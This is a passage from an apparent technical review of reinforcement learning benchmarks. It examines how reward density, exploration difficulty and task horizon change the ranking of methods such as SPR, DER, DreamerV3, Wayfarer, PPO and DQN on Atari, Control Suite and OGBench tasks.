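Two games outside the dense group, Boxing and Up'n Down, also inflate the overall gap. They add 0.12 and 0.09 to it, about half of the 0.43. Without them, SPR's average over the remaining 23 games is 1.8 times DER's, the same ratio as on the dense games. So in these scores, the fall in the ratio comes from two games with very large SPR scores and may have nothing to do with reward density.

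Better data are available. Agarwal and colleagues ran both methods 100 times per game, and *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023) lists the resulting averages. Repeating the calculation with those scores gives:

| Games | DER, original scores | SPR, original scores | Ratio | DER, 100 runs | SPR, 100 runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
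| Without Boxing and Up'n Down | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 7 dense-reward games | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

With 100 runs, SPR's lead on the dense games is only 0.04, so the larger dataset supports the original claim more strongly than the scores in Tomar and colleagues' table do. The lead also shrinks in relative terms, though the ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.4 for all games except Boxing and Up'n Down.

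With 100 runs, Bank Heist accounts for about four-fifths of SPR's remaining lead on the dense games, and without it the two methods average 0.14 and 0.13. SPR's scores on Bank Heist also vary a lot between runs. In *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a newer method, SPR averaged 180 points over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 432. Moving from one end of that interval to the other would change a seven-game average by 0.08, twice SPR's lead with 100 runs.

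The pattern is clearer for DrQ. In the 100-run data, DrQ with the standard evaluation settings averages 0.48 over the 25 games and DER averages 0.36. On the dense games they score 0.15 and 0.14, so DrQ's lead nearly disappears.

Tomar and colleagues also tested which part of SPR helps. Without augmentation, SPR's average over the 25 games fell from 0.72 to 0.36, close to DER's 0.30, so its self-predictive loss seems to need augmentation to give large gains. But adding augmentation to DER lowered its average from 0.30 to 0.10. They attribute this drop to DER predicting a whole distribution of returns instead of a single average.

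That explanation is doubtful. Rainbow also predicts a distribution of returns, yet in the paper that introduced SPR, adding augmentation to a Rainbow agent with SPR's settings doubled its mean score, from 0.24 to 0.48. The failure may come from DER's settings or from how the augmentation was added. Augmentation did improve DER's score on seven of the 25 games, including Pong, where it rose from −19.3 to 6.4.

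### How far the design supports the conclusion

The study names four properties but doesn't isolate all of them. Horizon is the clearest omission, because none of the eight categories groups tasks by how far ahead the agent must look. Tomar and colleagues did vary how many steps ahead the baseline's own model predicted during training, and longer predictions lowered scores on all six robot tasks. But prediction length is a setting of the method, so this result gives little evidence about whether long-horizon tasks would favour different methods.

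Action space varies together with almost everything else. The tasks with discrete actions are all Atari games, and those with continuous actions are all simulated robots. The two groups also differ in the underlying agent (DER for Atari, SAC for robots), the amount of training and the scoring. Tomar and colleagues found that the baseline's two predictions helped on robot tasks even without distractors but did little on Atari, and suggested that the type of action might be why. Any of the other differences could explain this result equally well.

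The evidence on sparse reward comes from one robot task, which always had a video background. No category includes that task with a plain background or with dense reward, so the results can't separate the effect of sparse reward from the effect of the video background.

Tomar and colleagues say that they always represented a family by its best-performing algorithm, which creates another problem for comparisons between families. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours families with more candidates, and one family can be represented by different algorithms in different categories. For example, reconstruction is represented by Dreamer in C8 and TIA in C4. The study also doesn't seem to have followed this rule throughout. CURL represents the contrastive family in C5, although PI-SAC, another contrastive method, did significantly better than CURL on control tasks with augmentation.

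Several scores also come from other papers, which used different amounts of training or different scoring rules. The DBC and TIA results come from the papers that introduced those methods. On Atari, Dreamer had 1 million training steps, while the other methods had 100,000.

The CURL Atari scores in Tomar and colleagues' table are inflated because they use the best result during training, a practice Agarwal and colleagues criticised. This changes the ranking on the seven dense games, where CURL beats DER by 0.14 to 0.12 in the table, but DER beats CURL by 0.14 to 0.11 in the 100-run data.

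The result on distractors is the best supported. Tomar and colleagues tested Dreamer, SAC and the baseline on the same robot tasks with and without a video background, so only the background changed. Dreamer was the best method without the video but often lost to the baseline with it, while the baseline's scores barely changed. The experiment that added reconstruction to the baseline supports the same explanation.

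SPR and DrQ lead DER by much less on the seven dense-reward Atari games than on the full set. This gap can't show that dense reward is the cause, because there are only seven games, one outlier dominates them, and they are also hard to explore.

The study therefore gives good evidence that rankings can depend on the kind of task, but much weaker evidence about which task properties are responsible. Tomar and colleagues' claim that the properties of the evaluation problems "matter the most" goes beyond this evidence, because they never measured how much of the variation in scores each property explains.

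### What later work took up

Distractors became the most developed of the four categories. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark in which agents learn from recorded robot data, similarly found that representations that reconstructed the images accurately were not robust to visual distractors and led to worse policies.

Later studies also divided distractors into smaller groups. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tested world-model methods separately on backgrounds unrelated to the agent's actions and on complex distractors that a model could learn to predict. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) compared five metric-learning methods on 14 pixel-based tasks with six types of distraction, and on 20 state-variable tasks with ten levels of noise. It measured both the reward the agent earned and how well each encoder filtered out the distraction. The comparison addresses a gap in the 2021 study,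 which had results for metric losses in only two of the eight categories.

MR.Q, a later method by Fujimoto and colleagues, also uses the baseline's two predictions. Amy Zhang co-authored both the MR.Q paper and the 2021 study. MR.Q is designed to work across benchmarks without separate tuning for each one. This is a different response to the same problem, because knowing a task's category would matter less if one method did well in every category.

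Averages over the whole benchmark are still used on Atari 100k. *NASDAQ* reports the mean, median and interquartile mean over the benchmark. It also lists a score with a confidence interval for each game, so readers could group the games by reward density themselves, as the recalculation above does for SPR and DER.

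## Does reward density change which method wins?

Reward density can change which method wins, mainly on tasks where the agent has to search for its first reward. When rewards are rare but easy to reach, methods score about the same as they do with frequent rewards. A category called "sparse reward" can contain both kinds of task.

### Measuring reward density

The simplest measure of reward density is the share of steps on which the agent receives a reward, excluding any reward that is the same at every step, because it gives no guidance. This share depends on the agent's policy. In the ball-in-cup task, a skilled agent is rewarded on most steps because the ball stays in the cup, while a random agent is almost never rewarded. Researchers who report the share therefore need to name the policy they used to measure it. A random policy is a sensible choice because untrained agents behave much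 like it.

A second measure doesn't need a policy. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, built small artificial tasks whose difficulties researchers can adjust one at a time. Some of these tasks reward a sequence of n states rather than a single state, and their density is

reward density = number of rewarded sequences / number of possible sequences of length n

The experiments use eight states, two of which end the episode. Sequences use the other six states without repeats, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences of length three. At a density of 0.25, the task rewards 30 of them. No one could list every sequence of screens in an Atari game, so the practical measure there is the share of steps that give a reward.

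### Exploration difficulty and reward delay

Exploration difficulty is how unlikely random actions are to find the behaviour that earns reward. Sparse reward often makes exploration hard, but either can occur without the other. In Pong, the agent gets a reward only when someone wins a point, yet agents learn the game with very simple exploration. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent constantly earns points by eating dots, but random variations on that behaviour rarely lead to the best strategies.

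How hard a task is to explore also depends on the method. In Freeway, the agent scores only when its chicken reaches the far side of the road. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that after 200 million frames of training, DQN scored 30.6 and A3C, an actor-critic method, scored 0.

Reward delay is the time between a behaviour and the reward it earns. In Space Invaders, a shot takes a while to hit an enemy ship. The agent's moves in the meantime have no effect on that reward, but the learning algorithm may give them some of the credit. Rajan and colleagues added extra delay to Q*bert and found that DQN did worse, although a delay barely changes the number of rewards.

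They also varied reward density on its own in their artificial tasks. One DQN agent's score rose in proportion to the density, but the scores of the other agents in the same software package did not. Density therefore changed the comparison, but probably because of one exploration setting, since this agent kept taking random actions at a fixed rate while the others reduced theirs during training.

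### The 2016 Atari taxonomy

Most claims about sparse reward in Atari rely on a taxonomy that Bellemare and colleagues included in their 2016 paper. They first asked whether local exploration is enough to find a high-scoring policy. An example is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it thinks best and occasionally takes a random one. If this is enough, the game is easy to explore, and otherwise it is hard. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, reprinted the list:

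| Exploration | Subgroup | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Human-optimal (28) | Assault, Asterix, Asteroids, Atlantis, Battle Zone, Berzerk, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Centipede, Chopper Command, Crazy Climber, Defender, Demon Attack, Double Dunk, Enduro, Fishing Derby, Gopher, Ice Hockey, James Bond, Name This Game, Phoenix, Pong, River Raid, Robotank, Skiing, Space Invaders, Star Gunner |
| Easy | Score exploit (8) | Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham, Up'n Down |
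| Hard | Dense reward (10) | Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert, Surround, Wizard of Wor, Zaxxon |
| Hard | Sparse reward (7) | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

In human-optimal games, agents like DQN perform at or above human level. In score-exploit games, they score highly without playing the game as a person would. The list covers 53 of the usual 57 games and leaves out Tennis, Time Pilot, Video Pinball and Yars' Revenge.

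The taxonomy's "dense reward" label covers only ten games, which are hard to explore even though they give reward often. Breakout and Space Invaders also give reward often, but they are in the easy half, which the taxonomy doesn't divide by density. A method that does badly on the "dense reward" games may therefore be exploring poorly. This affects the study by Tomar and colleagues, whose "dense" Atari category consists of seven of these ten games.

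The labels also have no numerical threshold, and they reflect the agents of 2016. Some were doubtful even then. Asteroids, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey and Skiing are labelled human-optimal, but in the same paper DQN did not score 50% better than random play on any of them. Freeway is in the hardest group, yet the original DQN scored 30.8 there, slightly above the human reference of 29.6.

The seven sparse games make up 12% of the usual 57 Atari games. A method that went from random play to human level on all seven would raise its mean human-normalised score by only 0.12. Atari 100k includes only two of the seven, Freeway and Private Eye, which make up 8% of its games.

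### Why sparse reward can favour different methods

Value-based methods learn by moving each value estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If every reward so far has been zero, the estimates for all actions settle near zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing between actions and can only find its first reward by chance.

Luck runs out quickly as the required sequence gets longer. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a chain in which the agent must choose the one correct action out of A at each of n steps, and any mistake ends its chances of a reward. The probability that at least one of m random attempts succeeds is

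P = 1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 random attempts, the probability of reaching the reward at least once is about 63% for a chain of three steps and about one in ten million for a chain of ten. These probabilities are the same for attempts inside a perfect world model, so planning by random sampling doesn't solve the problem either.

Montezuma's Revenge is the standard Atari example of sparse reward. To get the first reward, the agent has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy and climb up to a key. DQN with ε-greedy exploration scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

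Sparse reward can also cause the feature collapse that Tomar and colleagues described. A reconstruction loss helps against this, but it doesn't lead the agent to a reward it hasn't found.

An agent trained with an exploration bonus receives the game's reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such bonuses as popular where rewards are weak or sparse. Some depend on how often the agent has visited a state, and others on how badly a network predicts what happens next.

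Counting visits is difficult in Atari because the exact same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues instead trained a model that gives each screen a probability. If the probability is ρ before the model trains on the screen once more and ρ′ afterwards, the screen's pseudo-count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if one more viewing of a screen raises its probability from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count N is about 10, as if the agent had seen the screen ten times. The bonus is 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

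Because the bonus fades, the agent has to learn from it quickly. Ostrovski and colleagues tested DQN with a bonus, with a change that made it learn partly from each episode's actual return, with both, and with neither. On the hardest sparse games, neither addition gave a significant benefit alone, but the two together produced rapid progress. On Q*bert and Zaxxon, both in the taxonomy's hard, dense group, most of the improvement came from learning from actual returns, and the bonus hurt performance.

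### Do exploration bonuses win only on sparse games?

Bellemare and colleagues list scores for A3C with and without their bonus after 200 million frames. Sorting the scores they measured with randomness in the emulator by the taxonomy gives:

| Category | Games | Higher with bonus | Higher without bonus | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exploration | 36 | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Hard, dense reward | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
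| Hard, sparse reward | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the bonus to A3C raises the score on five of the seven sparse games and on about half of the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the five gains are tiny (from 94.9 to 100 on Private Eye, and from 2,157 to 2,176 on Solaris). On Montezuma's Revenge the score rose from about 0 to 143, which is 3% of the human reference. Freeway is the only sparse game where the bonus brought A3C close to human level. Some of the largest gains came outside the sparse group, on Kangaroo (47 to 5,476) and Zaxxon (121 to 7,956).

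Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested more carefully whether bonuses work across categories. They added each bonus to the same Rainbow agent and trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions, because earlier papers had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. They compared pseudo-counts, two prediction-error bonuses (ICM and RND), plain ε-greedy exploration, and NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights. They tuned all the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

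- **Montezuma's Revenge:** ε-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached about 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts, the oldest of the bonuses, reached about 5,000, slightly above the human reference of 4,753.
- **Other hard, sparse games:** on Freeway, Gravitar, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, which won by a significant margin on Gravitar.
- **Mostly easy games:** on the original Atari training set, pseudo-counts did worse on every game except Seaquest. ICM and RND only matched ε-greedy.

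Pseudo-counts clearly beat ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge but lost to it on most of the easy games. Tuning on one game could explain part of this, since a strong bonus that suits Montezuma's Revenge may distract the agent elsewhere. Taïga and colleagues also left out other techniques that the original RND agent used, so their results probably understate how well that agent performs.

All six games are labelled sparse, but the ranking of methods on Montezuma's Revenge didn't carry over to the other five. Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on those five may have come from better learning algorithms. A fuller version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), raises the same possibility for recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge.

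### Sparse and dense versions of the same robot task

The effect of reward density is easier to isolate in the Control Suite than in Atari, where games differ in many other ways. In nine of the 28 Control Suite tasks that Chang and colleagues use, the reward is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the other 19, the agent gets partial credit for being close.

Chang and colleagues ran eight methods on all 28 tasks, with ten runs per task and a million steps per run. Five of the methods build on MR.Q or TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC. MR.Q + MPC simply adds planning to MR.Q. MRS.Q, their own method, also adds planning but takes the lowest of ten value estimates, to avoid being too optimistic. TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM are versions of TD-MPC2 that keep the policy close to the actions the planner chooses. SimbaV2 doesn't plan. These are the mean scores, sorted by type of reward:

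| Method | 9 all-or-nothing tasks | 19 graded tasks | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 930 | 827 | 860 |
| SimbaV2 | 928 | 793 | 836 |
| MR.Q | 925 | 793 | 835 |
| BOOM | 947 | 780 | 833 |
| MRS.Q | 821 | 800 | 807 |
| TD-MPC2 | 915 | 717 | 781 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 939 | 673 | 758 |
| MR.Q + MPC | 694 | 631 | 651 |

MRS.Q ranks second on tasks with graded rewards and seventh on tasks with all-or-nothing rewards, and TD-M(PC)² does the reverse. But all nine all-or-nothing tasks involve simple machines with one or two motors, while the graded tasks include the dog and the humanoid. TD-M(PC)² does badly on several of these bigger bodies, so its change in rank may have little to do with reward density.

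Two pairs of tasks avoid this problem, because each uses the same cart and pole and changes only the reward. In the balancing task the pole starts almost upright, so even the sparse version rewards the agent from the beginning. In the swing-up task the pole hangs down, and the sparse version gives nothing until the agent has swung it up. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Balance, dense | Balance, sparse | Swing-up, dense | Swing-up, sparse |
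|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 993 | 997 | 881 | 813 [756, 848] |
| SimbaV2 | 999 | 935 | 881 | 821 [773, 849] |
| TD-MPC2 | 998 | 970 | 879 | 676 [425, 849] |
| BOOM | 996 | 1,000 | 878 | 847 [847, 849] |
| TD-M(PC)² | 996 | 999 | 877 | 847 [847, 849] |
| MR.Q | 999 | 1,000 | 866 | 798 [779, 818] |
| MRS.Q | 995 | 1,000 | 866 | 623 [424, 788] |
| MR.Q + MPC | 974 | 1,000 | 687 | 608 [202, 829] |

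Sparse reward separates the methods only when they have to explore to find it. It makes little difference to balancing. On swing-up, seven of the eight methods score between 866 and 881 with dense reward, but the same seven range from 623 to 847 with sparse reward.

The wide intervals suggest that some runs never found the reward. For example, eight runs scoring 845 and two scoring zero would produce TD-MPC2's mean of 676. If some runs did fail this way, the methods differ more in how reliably they find the reward than in how well they swing the pole up.

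The table gives only weak evidence that the order of the methods reverses. TD-MPC2 beats MR.Q by 13 points with dense reward and trails it by 122 with sparse reward, but their intervals overlap in the sparse case. BOOM and TD-M(PC)² clearly beat MR.Q with sparse reward, but they also beat it with dense reward. It is safer to conclude that small differences between the methods under dense reward became large under sparse reward.

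MRS.Q may score low on sparse-reward tasks because of how it explores. Chang and colleagues removed the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions, because planning already varies them. When they put the noise back, the average Control Suite score fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report only the average for each benchmark in this test, so the noise could still have helped on the few tasks with hard-to-find rewards.

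### Wayfarer on ten difficult Atari games

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) shows a clearer reversal. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns skills lasting several steps, known as options. Without using any reward from the game, it learns features that change slowly during play, such as which part of the game world the agent is in, and trains each option to increase or decrease one of them. A separate network, trained on the game's reward, then chooses among 18 joystick actions and 10 options.

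Options shorten the search for the first reward. Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 individual decisions, but only a few when the agent uses a sequence of options.

They tested Wayfarer on ten games chosen because agents had made slow progress on them. Six are in the taxonomy's sparse group. The table shows mean scores over the last tenth of 200 million frames:

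| Game | Taxonomy group | Random play | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Sparse | 0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Sparse | 0 | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall | Sparse | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Private Eye | Sparse | 25 | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Solaris | Sparse | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
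| Venture | Sparse | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |
| Surround | Hard, dense | −10 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Beam Rider | Easy | 364 | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Pong | Easy | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Skiing | Easy | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |

Converting these to human-normalised scores and averaging by group gives:

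| Games | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sparse games | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 4 other games | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| All 10 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Wayfarer ranks first on the sparse games and last on the others, and Rainbow's ranking is the reverse. DreamerV3 has a slightly higher overall mean than Wayfarer, but this lead depends on its Beam Rider score, which is more than twice the human reference.

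The reversal comes from a few games. Wayfarer's lead on the sparse group comes from Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. All four agents beat the human reference on Freeway, none gets a positive score on Pitfall, and DreamerV3 wins easily on Solaris. Wayfarer's weakness on the other group comes from Beam Rider and Skiing. Skiing fits poorly in an easy group, since DreamerV3 and Wayfarer both score below random play on it.

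Differences in the game settings probably don't explain Wayfarer's lead over Rainbow and IQN. The Rainbow and IQN scores come from earlier runs without sticky actions, with fewer joystick actions and with information about lost lives, all of which may make the games easier. The comparison with DreamerV3 is looser because DreamerV3 gathers experience from several copies of a game at once.

Lintunen and Machado also tested versions of Wayfarer with parts removed, using three runs per game and 100 million frames. The full agent's mean score over the ten games was 1.21 times that of the version without options. A version that used options only to explore, without learning when they were worth choosing, was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Even between two versions of the same agent, the advantage depended on how hard the rewards were to find.

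## What is a task's horizon, and does it change which method wins?

A long horizon can change which method wins, but researchers use "horizon" for several different quantities. A task can be long by one measure and short by another, so researchers have to specify which measure they mean when they make claims about long-horizon tasks.

### Measures that share the name

Some tasks, such as those in the Control Suite, have episodes with a fixed number of steps, while others end when the agent succeeds or fails. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, warns that stopping early tends to speed up training because the agent spends fewer steps in situations it can no longer influence.

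Progress per step also varies between tasks. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026), episodes in the same maze layout last up to 1,000 steps for a four-legged robot and 4,000 for a humanoid.

The discount horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … in the discounted return. It is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and about 333 when γ = 0.997. In Atari, where an agent makes 15 decisions a second, these horizons are about 7 and 22 seconds of play. A reward 500 steps away keeps 22% of its value at γ = 0.997 but less than 1% at γ = 0.99. Researchers usually choose γ to make training work, so the discount horizon describes the method more than the task.

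Reward delay, the time between a behaviour and its reward, can be short even in a long episode. In Space Invaders, for example, a shot that hits earns its reward soon after it is fired.

The number of steps a method looks ahead is a property of the method alone. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) train a model that can predict the state any number of steps ahead, and they cap that number to keep training stable. They define "effective horizon" as 1/(1 − λγ), where λ controls how much weight distant predictions get. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, it is about 9 steps on every task. Other researchers use the same term for a property of the task, and that is the meaning that matters for sorting tasks into categories.

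### The effective horizon of a task

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define the effective horizon through a very simple search algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It works on deterministic tasks, where the same actions always lead to the same result:

1. From the first state, list every sequence of the next k actions. With A actions to choose from, there are Aᵏ sequences.
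2. Play each sequence m times, taking random actions from there to the end of the episode, and average the returns.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average and permanently keep its first action.
4. Replay the kept actions to reach the next state, and repeat until the episode ends.

If an episode has T steps, the search runs T times, tries Aᵏ sequences each time, and plays m episodes of T steps for each sequence. That comes to T² × Aᵏ × m steps, or T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the exponent, using whichever k makes it smallest:

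H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

Here mₖ is the smallest number of random playthroughs that lets the algorithm find the best policy at least half the time. If no number is enough for a given k, Hₖ is infinite.

In a corridor of 100 steps, each step offers one right action and one wrong one. Each right action earns 1, and the first wrong action ends all further reward. With k = 1, the search tries each action once and then plays randomly. The right action always earns at least 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so one playthrough of each is enough to identify the right one. H is therefore 1 + log₂ 1 = 1, and the search needs 100² × 2 = 20,000 steps. In the worst case, a task with the same episode length and number of actions could take about 6 × 10³¹ steps.

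Delaying all of the corridor's reward until the end leaves the totals the same, so H is still 1. If the corridor instead gives a single reward for getting all 100 actions right, random play after a right first action succeeds with probability 1/2⁹⁹. H is then about 100, however the search divides its effort between k and m.

| Corridor of 100 steps | Episode length | Longest reward delay | Effective horizon |
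|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each right action | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Same rewards, paid at the end | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| One reward for a perfect run | 100 | 99 | About 100 |

A larger k is necessary when random play gives misleading results. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another gives no reward but leads to a choice of four actions, one of which gives a reward of 2. Random play after the second action averages a reward of 0.5, so with k = 1 the search tends to choose the first, and more playthroughs make that mistake more likely. With k = 2 it finds the reward of 2 directly, so H = 2.

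Laidlaw and colleagues also calculate that the effective horizon is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, a game that the 2016 taxonomy puts in its hardest group. That bound gives an estimate of about 180 million steps to learn the task, compared with around 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO, a widely used policy-learning method, and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the lower estimate was more than 100 times too high.

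### How well it predicts PPO and DQN

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 tasks for which they could compute exact solutions. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of generated video games) and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They used a program to list every reachable state of each task, which was possible only because they cut the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. BRIDGE therefore covers only the opening of each Atari game.

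On 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can act optimally by computing how well each action would turn out if all later actions were random and picking the best. GORP can solve these tasks with k = 1. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps on 80 of these 104 tasks (77%), but on only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Laidlaw and colleagues then used several measures separately to predict how many steps PPO and DQN would need. The correlations below compare the predicted and actual order of the tasks each method solved. The typical error is the median factor by which the predictions were off. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the measure correctly predicted success or failure.

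| Measure | PPO: correlation | Typical error | Accuracy | DQN: correlation | Typical error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for T and A | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% | 0.15 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 76% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% | 0.27 | 4 × 10⁶ | 85% |
| Number of states × actions × steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 0.31 | 31 | 77% |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 1 × 10⁵ | 75% | 0.58 | 8 × 10⁴ | 85% |
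| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 0.74 | 67 | 86% |
| The other method's actual result | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% | 0.77 | 2.3 | 99% |

The effective horizon ranks the tasks better than any rival formula, and about as well as one method's results rank them for the other. It is less impressive at predicting whether DQN will succeed. DQN solved 117 tasks, or 75% of the total, so always predicting success would be 75% accurate, and two rival measures reach 85%.

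These results show how hard a task is for both methods, but not which method wins. DQN solved 22 more tasks than PPO, and PPO solved only two that DQN did not. More surprisingly, GORP itself found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN on more than half of the BRIDGE tasks. On seven full-length Atari games without randomness, it beat both PPO and DQN on two and at least one of them on three more. A method that only memorises a good sequence of actions can do well when the effective horizon is short and nothing is random, as the Brute does on Atari without sticky actions.

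### Adding randomness

GORP depends on returning to exactly the same state, so it fails when the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added sticky actions to all 155 BRIDGE tasks and replaced the averages with a neural network that estimates how well each action turns out under random play. They call this algorithm SQIRL. They also redefined the effective horizon without reference to GORP. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

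H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δₖ²))

where Δₖ is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best one after k − 1 steps of lookahead on top of random play. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 0.1, H̄ is 1 + log₄ 100, or about 4.3. Halving the gap raises it by exactly 1, because telling two similar actions apart takes four times as many samples.

In more than half of the sticky-action tasks, the policy obtained with k = 1 still earns at least 95% of the best possible return. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks on which both failed. The number of steps it needed correlated with PPO's at 0.83 and with DQN's at 0.56, while PPO's and DQN's correlated with each other at 0.48. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL's k and m separately for each task, so they present it as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical rival.

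| Method | BRIDGE tasks solved, deterministic | BRIDGE tasks solved, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95 | 96 |
| DQN | 117 | 76 |
| SQIRL | – | 69 |
| GORP | – | 26 |

DQN leads PPO by 22 tasks without randomness and trails it by 20 when sticky actions add randomness. This is the largest change in ranking in the BRIDGE results, and it comes from randomness rather than the horizon. The two studies may also have used different settings for PPO and DQN.

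### The Effective Horizon Challenge

If many popular tasks have short effective horizons, good results on them are weak evidence of how a method will do on tasks with long ones. *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025 workshop) introduced 43 tasks with much longer effective horizons. These tasks otherwise look easy, with few states, short episodes, no randomness and shaped rewards, which are extra rewards that guide the agent.

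PPO found an optimal policy on 8 of the 43 tasks (19%) and DQN on 12 (28%), compared with 61% and 75% on deterministic BRIDGE. A long effective horizon lowered both scores substantially, but DQN stayed ahead. A difference of four tasks is too small to show much about the size of DQN's lead. Finding an optimal policy is also a strict test, since a method that earns 99% of the best return on a task counts as failing it.

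### Rankings in longer mazes

Goal-reaching tasks, where the horizon is the number of steps on the shortest path to the goal, give stronger evidence that horizon changes rankings. In the *OGBench* (2024) benchmark, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, then tries to reach five test goals per task. Its score is the percentage of successful attempts. The recordings already cover the maze, so the agent doesn't have to search for its first reward. The effective horizon measures how hard that search is, so it doesn't describe the difficulty of these tasks.

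The mazes come in three sizes, which *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to increase the distance between start and goal. The giant maze is twice the size of the large one, and the humanoid may need up to 3,000 steps to cross it.

*OGBench* compares six methods. GCBC copies the recorded actions. GCIVL and GCIQL learn values one step at a time. QRL learns the distance to the goal, and CRL learns from where the recorded journeys actually ended up. HIQL uses the same kind of value function as GCIVL but splits the policy in two, so that one part picks a nearby subgoal and the other picks the actions to reach it. These are mean success rates over eight runs, with a simple moving point and with the four-legged ant:

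| Maze | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 9 | 63 | 53 | 82 | 29 | 79 |
| Point, large | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Point, giant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
| Ant, medium | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant, large | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, giant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |

With the point agent, CRL rises from fifth place to third as the maze grows, because the scores of GCIVL and GCIQL fall sharply while CRL's hardly changes. With the ant, the top three methods keep their order at every size, but HIQL's lead over CRL grows from 1 point to 8 and then 49. A benchmark with only medium ant mazes would make HIQL and CRL look equally good.

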